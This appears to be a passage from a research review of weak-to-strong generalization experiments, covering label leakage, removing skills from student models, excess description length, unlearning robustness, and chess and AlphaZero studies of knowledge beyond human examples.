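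If the methods succeed because correctness is salient, making another feature more salient should hurt their performance even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Canavan and colleagues tested this with pairs of GSM8K solutions, one correct and one incorrect. They picked one solution from each pair at random and gave it an irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation or a character in the prompt who agreed with it. The methods they tested did worse when the feature was highly salient. The model could still remember or work out as much as before, but correctness was no longer the most obvious way to sort the solutions. ICM also cannot find a standard that isn't salient, such as a private preference for poems about the sun.

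### Whether the final answers had leaked

Another explanation for the GSM8K result would favour the view that withholding answers is enough. Although the verdicts were new, GSM8K dates from 2021, and its problems and final answers may well have been in the pretraining data. A model that has memorised a problem's answer, say 5, can judge a new solution by checking its last line. If that happened, the experimenters failed to withhold the answers, and the model's success is not evidence about methods or salience.

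Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they give several reasons to worry less about leaked labels. One is that zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. This is weak evidence, since the model clearly had some ability that the zero-shot prompt failed to bring out, and that ability could have been memory. Another is that they used ICM on a commercial assistant's training data, which was not in the pretraining data of the model they used, Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and code. This is better evidence against leaked labels, but helpfulness is a looser standard than mathematical correctness.

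*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on these models, allows a more direct check. Meta's researchers searched the pretraining data for eight-token sequences from each benchmark and counted a test item as contaminated if enough of its text appeared there. By this measure, 41% of GSM8K was contaminated. The researchers then estimated the gain from contamination by comparing accuracy on the whole benchmark with accuracy on the clean part. The estimated gain was 0.0 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, the size Wen and colleagues used for GSM8K, and 1.3 points for the largest model. The 8-billion-parameter model also solved only 57.2% of the problems, fewer than one would expect if it had memorised the answers.

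Even perfect recall of the contaminated problems would not fully explain the model's 77% accuracy. If the model judged every solution to those problems correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 41% + 59%/2 = 70.5%. This calculation assumes that the search found all the leaked problems, and it may have missed some that were reworded. The report warns that any such search method produces false positives and negatives. Leaked answers may have helped a little, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation.

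### The danger of removing too much

A defender of the standard experiment can accept all of this and reply that future models will have read human text too. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers train them on human data much as they do now. A superhuman coding assistant will have read code reviews, security reports and arguments about honesty, so it will know what people mean by safe code even when nobody can judge the code it writes. A student trained without any such text would be less like that assistant than today's students are. Using such a student would replace a test that may be too easy with one that is too hard.

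One commenter in an online discussion of the work by Burns and colleagues argues that if people can't judge an AI system's individual actions, it would be odd to train it on judgments they know to be nearly random. The commenter would rather finetune it to follow instructions on tasks people understand, and then tell it in general terms to do a good job and not hurt anyone. This would rely on the same human concepts that an experimenter might be tempted to remove.

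The reply is convincing against removing all human text, but it doesn't show that today's experiments are realistic. The text that makes correctness salient also makes human opinion salient. On grade-school mathematics the two agree, because a careful person's verdict is nearly always right, so a method that finds either will score well. On a superhuman task they may differ, and labels that follow human opinion could be just as predictable from one another as labels that follow the truth. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up work says that their confidence in ICM will depend on cases where an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. TruthfulQA comes closer to such a case because it is about popular mistakes, but people have also written many corrections of them.

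The reply also ignores a difference in skill. A superhuman system will read text by people who are no better at the task than its supervisors, because its supervisors are people. In the experiment, the weak supervisor stands in for people, but the student reads text by authors who are much better than the supervisor. To match the two situations, an experimenter would keep only text at or below the supervisor's level. In the multiplication task, the student could still read that a product is right or wrong, and that one can check the last digit and the rough size, but it could not read about long multiplication. This version of the objection is a reconstruction, although Burns and colleagues propose something similar for their chatbot experiment, which is to collect replies only from weaker models.

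### Removing the skill or only its demonstrations

One response to the objection is to remove the skill itself. Someone might doubt that an experimenter can remove the method and the standard of success while leaving the skill intact, since a model learns both largely from the same pages. They might also argue that a supervision method that works on a student without the skill would surely work on one that has it, so the result would at least be conservative.

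No published work appears to defend this remedy, and Yao and colleagues provide evidence against it. They evaluated hundreds of language-model checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. They report that weak-to-strong generalization is absent early in pretraining and then appears fairly abruptly. This isn't a direct test of removing a single skill, because pretraining supplies much more than that. But it suggests that weak labels have nothing to bring out in a student that has learned too little beforehand.

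The other remedy is to remove the human demonstrations and let the model acquire the skill another way. Burns and colleagues come closest to defending this in print, with their remarks on latent abilities and their small test with a self-supervised vision model. But they do not say that a sound experiment must exclude human demonstrations, or explain how to exclude them from a language model's training data.

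## Why elicitation fails when the skill is gone

An experimenter who removes the strong model's ability to multiply can still run all three rounds of finetuning and calculate a PGR. But the strong ceiling may fall to the weak supervisor's level, or finetuning on correct labels may raise it again by reteaching multiplication. Either way, PGR no longer measures how much of the model's existing ability the weak labels brought out.

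### A ceiling at the supervisor's level

Suppose the weak supervisor judges 60% of products correctly and, after the removal, the ceiling model manages 61%. If the student's true accuracy is 60.5%, its PGR should be (60.5 − 60) / (61 − 60) = 0.5. But researchers have to estimate these accuracies from a limited number of test items. For a model with true accuracy p tested on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60% accuracy and 1,000 items, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 1-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Even if both reference scores are exactly right, PGR comes out at about 2 when the student's measured score is one standard error too high, and about −1 when it is one standard error too low.

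The reference scores also have errors. If the supervisor and the ceiling model are scored on the same 1,000 items and their results differ on a fifth of them, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 points. The ceiling model then has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring below the supervisor. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point would take about 200,000 items. By contrast, with an intact model and a ceiling of 90%, an error of 1.5 points in the student's score changes PGR by only 0.05.

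The ceiling can also actually be below the supervisor. Yao and colleagues show this for a model without pretraining, in a simplified setting where a task is a direction in space. A random starting direction in d dimensions has a correlation of about 1/√d with the correct one, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. On the hard tasks they consider, training on correct labels doesn't strengthen this weak correlation, so the ceiling model does no better than an uninformed one, while the supervisor does at least somewhat better.

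PGR then becomes misleading. If the supervisor scores 60% and both the ceiling model and the student guess at 50%, PGR = (50 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 1, which is a perfect result even though the student has learned nothing. A student that reached 65% would get −0.5.

### A ceiling that correct labels have raised

The strong ceiling is a reasonable measure of what the model knows as long as correct labels only bring out what it already has. But a model that has lost the ability to multiply may relearn it from a large enough set of correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 62%, and the ceiling model reaches 85% by relearning multiplication. PGR is then (62 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.08. The 25-point gap comes from an ability that the ceiling model acquired during the experiment and the student did not have, so the low PGR does not show that the weak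 labels failed to elicit it.

The model could not have learned the skill from the weak labels in the same way, because those labels depend only on a product's last digit and rough size. Even a million of them contain no information about how to work out the middle digits.

This argument depends on the supervisor's errors being systematic. If the supervisor could multiply but made random mistakes on 40% of items, the mistakes would average out over many labels, and a student could in principle learn multiplication from scratch. The student might need more than thirty times as many labels than if every label were correct, because a correct yes-or-no label can convey up to one bit of information, while a label with a 40% chance of being wrong can convey only about 0.03 bits. People who judge code they cannot follow seem more likely to make systematic errors, such as trusting code that looks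 tidy.

### How many labels the student needs

Accuracy alone does not show whether labels elicit a skill or teach it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start from the same zero-shot score, and both can improve with more data. The number of labels they need is more informative. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats its tasks as elicitation because a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs were often enough for a model to answer new questions on unrelated subjects, though it acknowledges that the boundary between eliciting and teaching can be unclear.

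Donoway and colleagues make the idea more precise with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on the i-th training label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label just before training on it. L is the finished model's average loss per label on new items. EDL therefore adds up how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end, which measures how much it learned from the labels that also applies to new items.

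Suppose two students each train on 1,000 correct labels and both end with an average surprise of 0.1 bits per label. The first can already multiply. It needs five labels to identify the task, at one bit each, and then predicts as well as it ever will. Its EDL is 5 + 995 × 0.1 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 4.5 bits. The second guesses on 600 labels, also at one bit each, before it learns to multiply, so its EDL is 600 + 400 × 0.1 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 540 bits. Their final accuracy may be identical, but the second student had to take in over a hundred times as much information.

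The first student needs so few examples because it only has to choose among things it can already do. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may show which is wanted. The second student has to assemble many pieces before it can generalise. If a skill has 100 pieces and each example reveals one at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average. Donoway and colleagues use this kind of model to explain why the amount learned per example can rise at first during teaching but falls from the start during elicitation.

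They also preview an experiment close to the multiplication case. First teaching a model multiplication in operator notation turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that when a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance.

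EDL is limited for this purpose because it varies with the training algorithm and doesn't reveal how a model makes its predictions. A student that has memorised the test products would need as few bits as one that can multiply, so EDL can show that an ability is present but not whether it is a skill or a set of remembered answers.

Another approach is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Training so few parameters leaves little room for the model to learn a new skill. An experimenter who suspects that correct labels are teaching the ceiling model new skills could give it only a few hundred labels, or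 let training adjust only a few thousand parameters. If the ceiling stays high under these limits, it is better evidence of what the model already knew.

### How fast the skill returns

A further test compares the damaged model with one that never had the skill. If both learn it from correct examples at the same speed, the removal probably worked. If the damaged model learns much faster, something useful remains.

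Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison with arithmetic. They trained one language model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a second, which they call the oracle, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle's outputs, including on multiplication and division, until the two behaved almost identically. They finetuned both on multiplication and division for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and focusing on whichever best restored the skill.

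The first model relearned multiplication and division much faster than the oracle did, even though neither skill had been visible in its outputs. A third model, which started from random parameters and was trained to imitate the same oracle, learned them about as slowly as the oracle. The skills had evidently survived in the first model's parameters.

Standard methods for making a model forget have the same weakness. The most successful one on arithmetic trained the model to spread its predictions evenly when given multiplication or division problems. Accuracy on those problems fell to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction was 80%. However, finetuning quickly restored the skill. When Lee and colleagues trained a new network to imitate this model, finetuning restored the skill more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as in the oracle.

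An experimenter who checks only that accuracy has fallen may believe the skill is gone when it is merely hidden. The ceiling would then recover quickly, and the experiment would test elicitation after all. It might even be a useful test, since a student that can multiply but doesn't show it is arguably more like a system with latent abilities than a student that never learned to multiply. But Lee and colleagues brought the skill back with real examples of it, so their results leave open whether a weak supervisor's labels could do the same.

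### What the student must have at the start

Theorists have tried to work out how much a student must have learned before weak labels can help it. Awano and Suzuki assume that a task depends on a single direction in a space with d dimensions. The student hasn't learned the direction, but pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller space with s dimensions. The supervisor is a small network that specialises in the task and has already learned nearly the right direction.

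Their main result is that the student finds the direction in a number of training steps that grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of d. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, many of the student's relevant units came close to the correct direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels had not done so after 20 million steps, partly because it drew its training items from the whole space instead of the smaller one. This supports the idea that eliciting a skill takes much less training than teaching it.

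It has little bearing on PGR, though, because in this theorem the supervisor's error limits how close the student can get. Awano and Suzuki's student surpasses its supervisor by learning the task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor lacks, whereas PGR measures whether the student outperforms the supervisor on the task itself.

Yao and colleagues' theory covers the case where the skill is gone. In their theory, weak labels pull a student towards the correct direction if it starts near enough. They assume that pretraining provides this start because the dominant pattern in its data lies close enough to the correct direction. In their simulations, a student with an initial correlation of 0.1 with that direction never outperformed its supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above soon did.

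In their tests of real language models, weak-to-strong generalization was absent from about the first 15 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model. A simple linear classifier's accuracy at reading the relevant concept from a checkpoint's internal activity predicted whether generalization succeeded better than the checkpoint's general skill at predicting text did. An experimenter could run the same check on a student after trying to remove a skill.

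In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) instead treat a strong model as a mixture of ways of responding, called concepts, each weighted by how readily the model uses it. The weak supervisor demonstrates the right concept badly. In one experiment, a weak model answers questions in the style of a pirate but gets facts wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to adopt the style without the mistakes. Their crucial assumption is that the strong model's mixture already contains the right concept.

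They prove that simply finetuning on the weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because the student learns the supervisor's mistakes along with the concept. Their alternative is to put n weakly labelled examples in a prompt, have the strong model produce new labels, and train on those. The error from choosing the wrong concept is then at most proportional to

((1 − a) / a) · e^(−ρn)

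where a is the weight of the right concept and ρ reflects how informative each example is.

This formula gives different results for a skill that is hard to elicit and one that is missing. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 6.8/ρ examples if the right concept has a weight of 0.1, and about 11.5/ρ if it has a weight of 0.001. A hundredfold drop in weight therefore requires only about 70% more examples. If the weight is zero, the bound is infinite for any number of examples. The formula assumes that the model treats the examples as independent, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. But if real models behave even roughly like this, low salience is a much smaller obstacle than the absence of the skill, and removing the skill is a poor way to imitate low salience.

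Somerstep and colleagues also argue for a stricter standard, under which weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the trained student beats the same strong model without any weak supervision. In their mathematics experiments, finetuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak labels often made it substantially worse. PGR can still be positive in such a case, because it measures the student's improvement over the supervisor rather than over the untrained student.

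### Poems about the sun

One published failure of elicitation was not caused by a missing skill, though it may look that way. Wen and colleagues had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they labeled that one better. They then applied ICM, which uses no supervisor, and described the task only as judging which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. The resulting labels were no better than random guesses.

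The model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, could surely read the poems and find the word "sun". It lacked the criterion, a private preference that nobody had told it and that was unrelated to the usual idea of a good poem. In the terms used by Somerstep and colleagues, the model had the right concept but no examples with which to select it. A supervisor's labels can provide those examples. A few correct labels should be enough to reveal such a simple rule, and a larger number of weak ones would probably work as well if their errors were random.

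A student that can't multiply has the opposite problem, because it may understand that it should call correct products true but be unable to tell which ones are correct. The poem experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the skill is gone, though it is a good reason not to rely on elicitation without a supervisor. It also fits the finding of Canavan and colleagues that no technique they tried was reliable under more realistic conditions.

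### Removing only part of the skill

The case for removing the skill, as reconstructed here, can answer many of these objections if the experimenter removes only part of it. Suppose the student keeps one-digit products, place value and addition, but has no method for multiplying larger numbers. To judge whether 3,417 × 6,082 = 20,782,194, it would have to combine sixteen one-digit products correctly. A superhuman system may have to combine what it knows in a similar way. Training on the weak labels could then draw on knowledge the student still has, but the student could not simply repeat a familiar procedure.

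If the student can combine the pieces, it has the skill, and the experimenter has removed only the human demonstrations of long multiplication. If it can't, it won't learn how from the supervisor's labels. Cases where the student would find the method with a little help are difficult, because whether the labels elicit the skill or teach it is a matter of degree. EDL could measure how much help the student needs.

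The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues is a partial removal of this kind. Their oracle had learned addition, and multiplication is repeated addition, yet it took much longer to learn multiplication than the model that had once been able to multiply. Knowing addition evidently helped much less than having the skill of multiplication. They did not test a model that hadn't learned addition, so it isn't clear how much addition helped.

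Lee and colleagues also built models with different amounts of residual skill. They shrank the parameters of a forgetful model, mixed in random noise, and trained the result to imitate the model as it was before the damage. On arithmetic, relearning became noticeably slower only when they shrank the old parameters by 55% or more. This method lets an experimenter control how much skill remains, but it leaves a weakened version of the whole skill rather than a chosen set of working parts. Simulations by Yao and colleagues suggest another difficulty, that a student may go from useful to useless within a fairly small range of settings.

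Choosing the parts is also hard, because they may combine into an unexpected way of doing the task. A student that has lost long multiplication but can add digits could check a product by casting out nines, an old method that adds a number's digits repeatedly until one digit remains. This reduces 3,417 to 6 and 6,082 to 7. Since 6 × 7 = 42, and 4 + 2 = 6, the correct product must also reduce to 6. The product 20,782,194 does, but the false product 20,792,194 reduces to 7.

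The check catches every change to a single digit except 0 to 9 or 9 to 0. If the false statements come from overwriting one digit at random, this student would reject about 98% of them without multiplying any large numbers. The ceiling would be almost perfect, and the experimenter might conclude that the removal had failed when the student was using another skill.

Partial removal can still make a reasonable experiment if the student performs well above the supervisor after training on only a few correct labels. The student then has enough ability for weak labels to elicit, whichever method it uses. But such an experiment only withholds demonstrations of the usual method from a student that can do the task anyway, so it no longer removes the skill in the relevant sense.

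## Skills learned without human examples

An experimenter can let the student keep the skill but change how the student learned it. The student would have learned to multiply from unlabelled data or from rewards, without human demonstrations.

Using skills that the student learned without human examples seems to avoid the main problem with each alternative. The student has a skill for the weak labels to elicit, and human text has not made that skill unusually easy to elicit. This approach also fits the most plausible account of how a system could surpass people at something, since no human can demonstrate superhuman performance. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent, but the claim that a sound experiment requires them is a reconstruction of their view.

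### AlexNet as a supervisor

Burns and colleagues tried the idea on photographs. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying images. It correctly classifies 56.6% of photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Their students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. This pretraining used no labels for what the pictures showed, from ImageNet or any other classification task.

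The researchers had AlexNet label 40,000 images. They then froze each DINO model and trained a linear probe on AlexNet's labels. They trained a second probe on the correct labels to measure the performance ceiling. They scored both probes on 10,000 other images.

| DINO model | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 = 0.58 |
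| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.42 |

With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the students' lead over AlexNet. ViT-B/8 is the more accurate student but has the lower PGR, because its ceiling is much higher.

The result is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't depend on leaked labels. It also rules out familiarity with questions and answers as the explanation, since a DINO model is trained without text and can't be prompted. But the experiment included no student whose pretraining included labels, so it can't show whether leakage would have raised these PGRs, as Burns and colleagues suspect it does on language tasks.

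People also influenced what the students learned, though less directly. DINO's pretraining images came from ImageNet itself, whose photographs people had collected category by category. A typical picture has one main object, of a kind people have a word for. A model that learns to group such pictures by content will tend to form groups that match the categories, even without seeing the category names.

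### What image probes can tell us about language models

A linear probe leaves the student unchanged, whereas the standard experiment finetunes it, but this difference matters little for the comparison. When Burns and colleagues froze their language models and trained only linear classifiers on top, overall accuracy was lower than with finetuning, but the trends were similar.

A more important difference is how much information the labels must supply. Suppose a DINO model has already sorted photographs into exactly the right 1,000 groups. It still has no way to tell which group is called "beagle". There are 1,000! ways to match the names to the groups, so the labels must supply about log₂(1,000!), or 8,500 bits, before the student can name everything correctly. In the multiplication task, a student that has separated right products from wrong ones needs only one bit, to identify which group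 to call true. The image experiment therefore partly tests how well the labels teach names that a language model would have learned from human text.

The supervisor's mistakes may also have been unusually harmless. In a separate experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce their errors perfectly. Students barely improved on these supervisors, but they improved substantially when the researchers replaced the errors with the same number of random ones. AlexNet and DINO learned in very different ways, so many of AlexNet's mistakes may be close to random noise for a probe on DINO's features. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing could probably reproduce human mistakes much more easily. The PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42 could therefore be too optimistic as a guide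 to language models, even though no labels leaked.

### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues used a language model in their chess experiments, but they withheld less. Each puzzle, taken from the website Lichess, gives the moves of a game up to some position, and the model must write the best next move. They trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, had it solve another 50,000 for the student to learn from, and tested on 5,000 more.

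The models' pretraining data included chess games in the same notation, but only games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, the level of a competent club player. The models had therefore seen a lot of human chess, but the players did not always choose the best move, and nobody had marked which moves were right.

Elo ratings give a rough idea of how often those players would have shown the model the right move. Lichess treats an attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, and rates both. Under the Elo formula, a player rated R solves a puzzle rated P with probability

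1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400))

A player rated 1800 should therefore solve 99% of puzzles rated 900, but only 9% of those rated 2200. These figures are approximate because many players in the data were stronger than 1800, people's puzzle ratings can differ from their ratings in games, and a puzzle's rating covers its whole solution while the model only had to find the first move. But they suggest that the degree of withholding in chess varies with the difficulty of the puzzle. The pretraining data was full of good demonstrations for easy puzzles, much as it was for the language tasks, but good demonstrations were rarer for the hardest puzzles, where a model that imitated its data would often make a plausible human mistake.

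PGR depended heavily on the difference in size between supervisor and student: it could exceed 40% when they were close in size, but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of what happened on the language tasks. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, so more faithful copying doesn't explain their lower PGR.

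Burns and colleagues also tested the pretrained models on the puzzles zero-shot, by having them continue the game. Larger models did better, and some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with only its pretraining. In those cases the weak labels suppressed more of the ability than they elicited. This is a serious problem for the method, because the pretrained model was only predicting what a person might play, and training on the labels should have shifted it from likely moves towards the best ones.

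Bootstrapping improved results on chess puzzles. The researchers had the smallest model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised an even larger one, and so on for three rounds, with fresh puzzles each time. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept increasing with student size where it had previously levelled off. Each step involved only a small gap between supervisor and student, and weak labels work well across small gaps in chess. On other tasks, bootstrapping helped little or not at all.

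In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned models using only correct labels on easy puzzles, with a maximum rating between 800 and 1300. Overall, the models improved on their zero-shot play, often even on puzzles rated 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, however, they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

This looks like evidence that the ability is harder to elicit where human demonstrations are scarce, but there are at least two other explanations. The models may have lacked the skill to solve more of the hard puzzles, so there was nothing more to elicit. Or training on easy puzzles may have taught them to look for obvious captures and checks, which works badly in difficult positions. Testing these explanations would require hard puzzles that are equally difficult for the model, some resembling positions that strong players handled well in the pretraining games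 and others not.

### Playing better than the training games

Chess can also be used to build a student that plays better than anyone in its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on Lichess games between players below a maximum rating. The training data included only moves and results, without pictures of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

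A model can outplay the players it learned from through a kind of majority vote. Suppose that, in some position, each of three players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder, different for each player. A model trained on all three learns the average of their habits, which gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If it picks moves in proportion to these probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time, no better than any of the players, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

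Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that reproduces its training data exactly can't beat the best player in it, because the model's expected score is an average of the players' scores. To beat that player, the models need a low sampling temperature, which makes them favour their most probable moves. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average gain per move was small, and most of it came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage.

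The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those players' moves varied less. The study was inspired by Maia 1, an earlier program that Zhang and Malach (2024) describe in a blog post. It imitates players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at around 1500.

This is close to the reconstructed proposal to let the student read only text at or below its supervisor's level. An experimenter could use a supervisor rated 1000 and train the student only on games by players up to that rating. The student would still have several hundred points of extra ability for the labels to elicit. However, Zhang and colleagues stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Good moves must already be common in the data, so this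 student has seen the skill demonstrated many times, mixed with mistakes.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, a model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. For example, if one person has written that a woman works for a certain firm, and another has written that the firm is in Oslo, a model can infer that she works in Oslo even if nobody has written that down.

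Denoising can make a model much more accurate than the writers it learns from. Abreu and colleagues simulated 100 writers who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest in random ways. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. But the correct answers were all in its training data, so an experimenter who wants to withhold answers can't count the model as having worked them out. Only skill generalization produces answers that aren't in the training data, and even then the model has learned each component from people.

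### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned without human games by starting with random parameters and playing against itself. It went on to beat the best human players and the previous generation of chess engines. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore possible continuations.

AlphaZero did learn by imitating good play, but it generated the examples itself. Training pushed the network towards the moves that its own search had chosen, which were usually better than the network's first suggestions. If a latent capability must be learned without any good examples, even AlphaZero's chess doesn't qualify. A useful definition should instead require that none of the examples came from people or from systems that learned from people.

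Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge in this system that people lack. They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they take the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search prefers and compare it with a worse sequence that the search rejected. They then look for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries' absolute values) that satisfies

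v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activity along the rejected one. The concept is thus something that the better plan has more of. The size limit keeps irrelevant features out.

Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in the relevant positions. This stage, which included finding a suitable earlier version, eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because features of human games described them at least as well as features of AlphaZero's games.

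Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, and the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves.

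A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, relates the study to the problem of extracting knowledge from superhuman systems. The study shows that people can extract some of a system's knowledge without knowing beforehand what it is. But it provides little evidence about whether weak labels would work, because AlphaZero's own search supplied the comparisons and the grandmasters learned from the system rather than supervising it.

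An earlier study comes nearer to that question, apparently by accident. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on AlphaZero to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 8, a chess engine from the generation AlphaZero had surpassed. Stockfish 8's evaluation function scores a position by formula, without looking ahead. In effect, a weaker system labelled the positions, and a probe on a stronger system learned from those labels. They then examined the positions where the probe and Stockfish disagreed most. In all 12 where the probe was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The probe seems to have picked up AlphaZero's anticipation of the capture, which the labels did not account for.

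That is what weak-to-strong generalization would look like for a skill learned without human examples. But the evidence is only anecdotal, because the researchers selected the most extreme cases and did not measure whether the probe judged positions better than Stockfish overall.

### Students without human concepts

The main objection to using students like AlphaZero is that removing human examples may also remove human concepts. A model that learned to multiply only by proposing products to a calculator program may have no concept of a true statement, or of somebody asking whether a sum is right. If weak labels then fail to elicit its skill, the reason could be that skills learned this way are hard to elicit, or that the student has no concept that matches what the labels are about. PGR can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because removing human examples changes how the skill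 is learned and may also change which concepts the student has.

The objection is stronger for the tasks that matter to supervision. A program that learned to write code only by passing automatic tests might be extremely capable and still have no concept of honesty or of what a user intended. If it were then trained on labels about honesty, it would have to learn that concept from scratch from the labels.

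One reply is that many human concepts arise without human examples. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for more than a hundred chess concepts, such as whether a king is in check or whether a player can capture the opposing queen. Linear probes could recover many of them, at least in part. Most were barely detectable until around 32,000 training steps, so the probes were relying on more than the information in the board position. Schut and colleagues found that even AlphaZero's novel plans often combined familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness near the enemy king, in ways that break the usual human principles.

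Some evidence suggests that the match also weakens as a system improves. Late in training, Stockfish's scores for threats became harder to predict from AlphaZero's network, and its scores for material became harder to predict from the network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a similar decline from the early to the deep layers of a single network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. Probes on the early layers detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but probes on the deep layers were only 50–65% accurate, which at the lower end is little better than guessing.

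Neither finding shows that the concepts are gone. A network's last layers have to output a move, so they may discard information that earlier layers used to find it. And when a strong player's assessment of threats differs from Stockfish 8's, Stockfish may be wrong. But chess is a favourable case for the reply, because the rules define check and capture, and anything that plays well has to keep track of them. Programming well does not similarly require a human or an AI to represent whether a user would approve of the code.

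### Learning one skill by reward

A better reply to the objection is to keep nearly all human text and change how the student learns one skill. The student would read about truth, error and people checking each other's sums, but nothing that shows how to multiply large numbers. It would then learn multiplication from the calculator program, with the test pairs held back, before training on the weak supervisor's labels. A comparison student would have the same ceiling but learn multiplication from school arithmetic books. If the comparison student's PGR were higher, the human demonstrations would be the likely reason. This design is a reconstruction, and no published experiment appears to have carried it out.

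It also resembles how developers build current systems, which learn first from human text and then from rewards. Researchers disagree about whether the second stage gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) is relevant to this question. It describes reinforcement learning in which a strong model works on mathematics problems while seeing a weaker model's wrong drafts. Afterwards, when given many attempts at each problem, the strong model found correct answers to more problems from recent editions of AIME, a difficult school competition.

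The score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. A model that had only become more consistent should gain little on it, so the improvement suggests that training brought out solutions the model had seldom or never reached before. According to the paper, the drafts prompted the model to explore but taught it nothing, and the ability was already there but dormant. The paper adds that the method would need a different setup for problems beyond the model's reach. This is weak-to-strong elicitation in a looser sense than Burns and colleagues use, because the weak model supplied drafts, not the labels that defined success. Reinforcement learning elicited the ability here, whereas the proposed experiment uses it to create the skill and then tests whether weak labels can elicit it.

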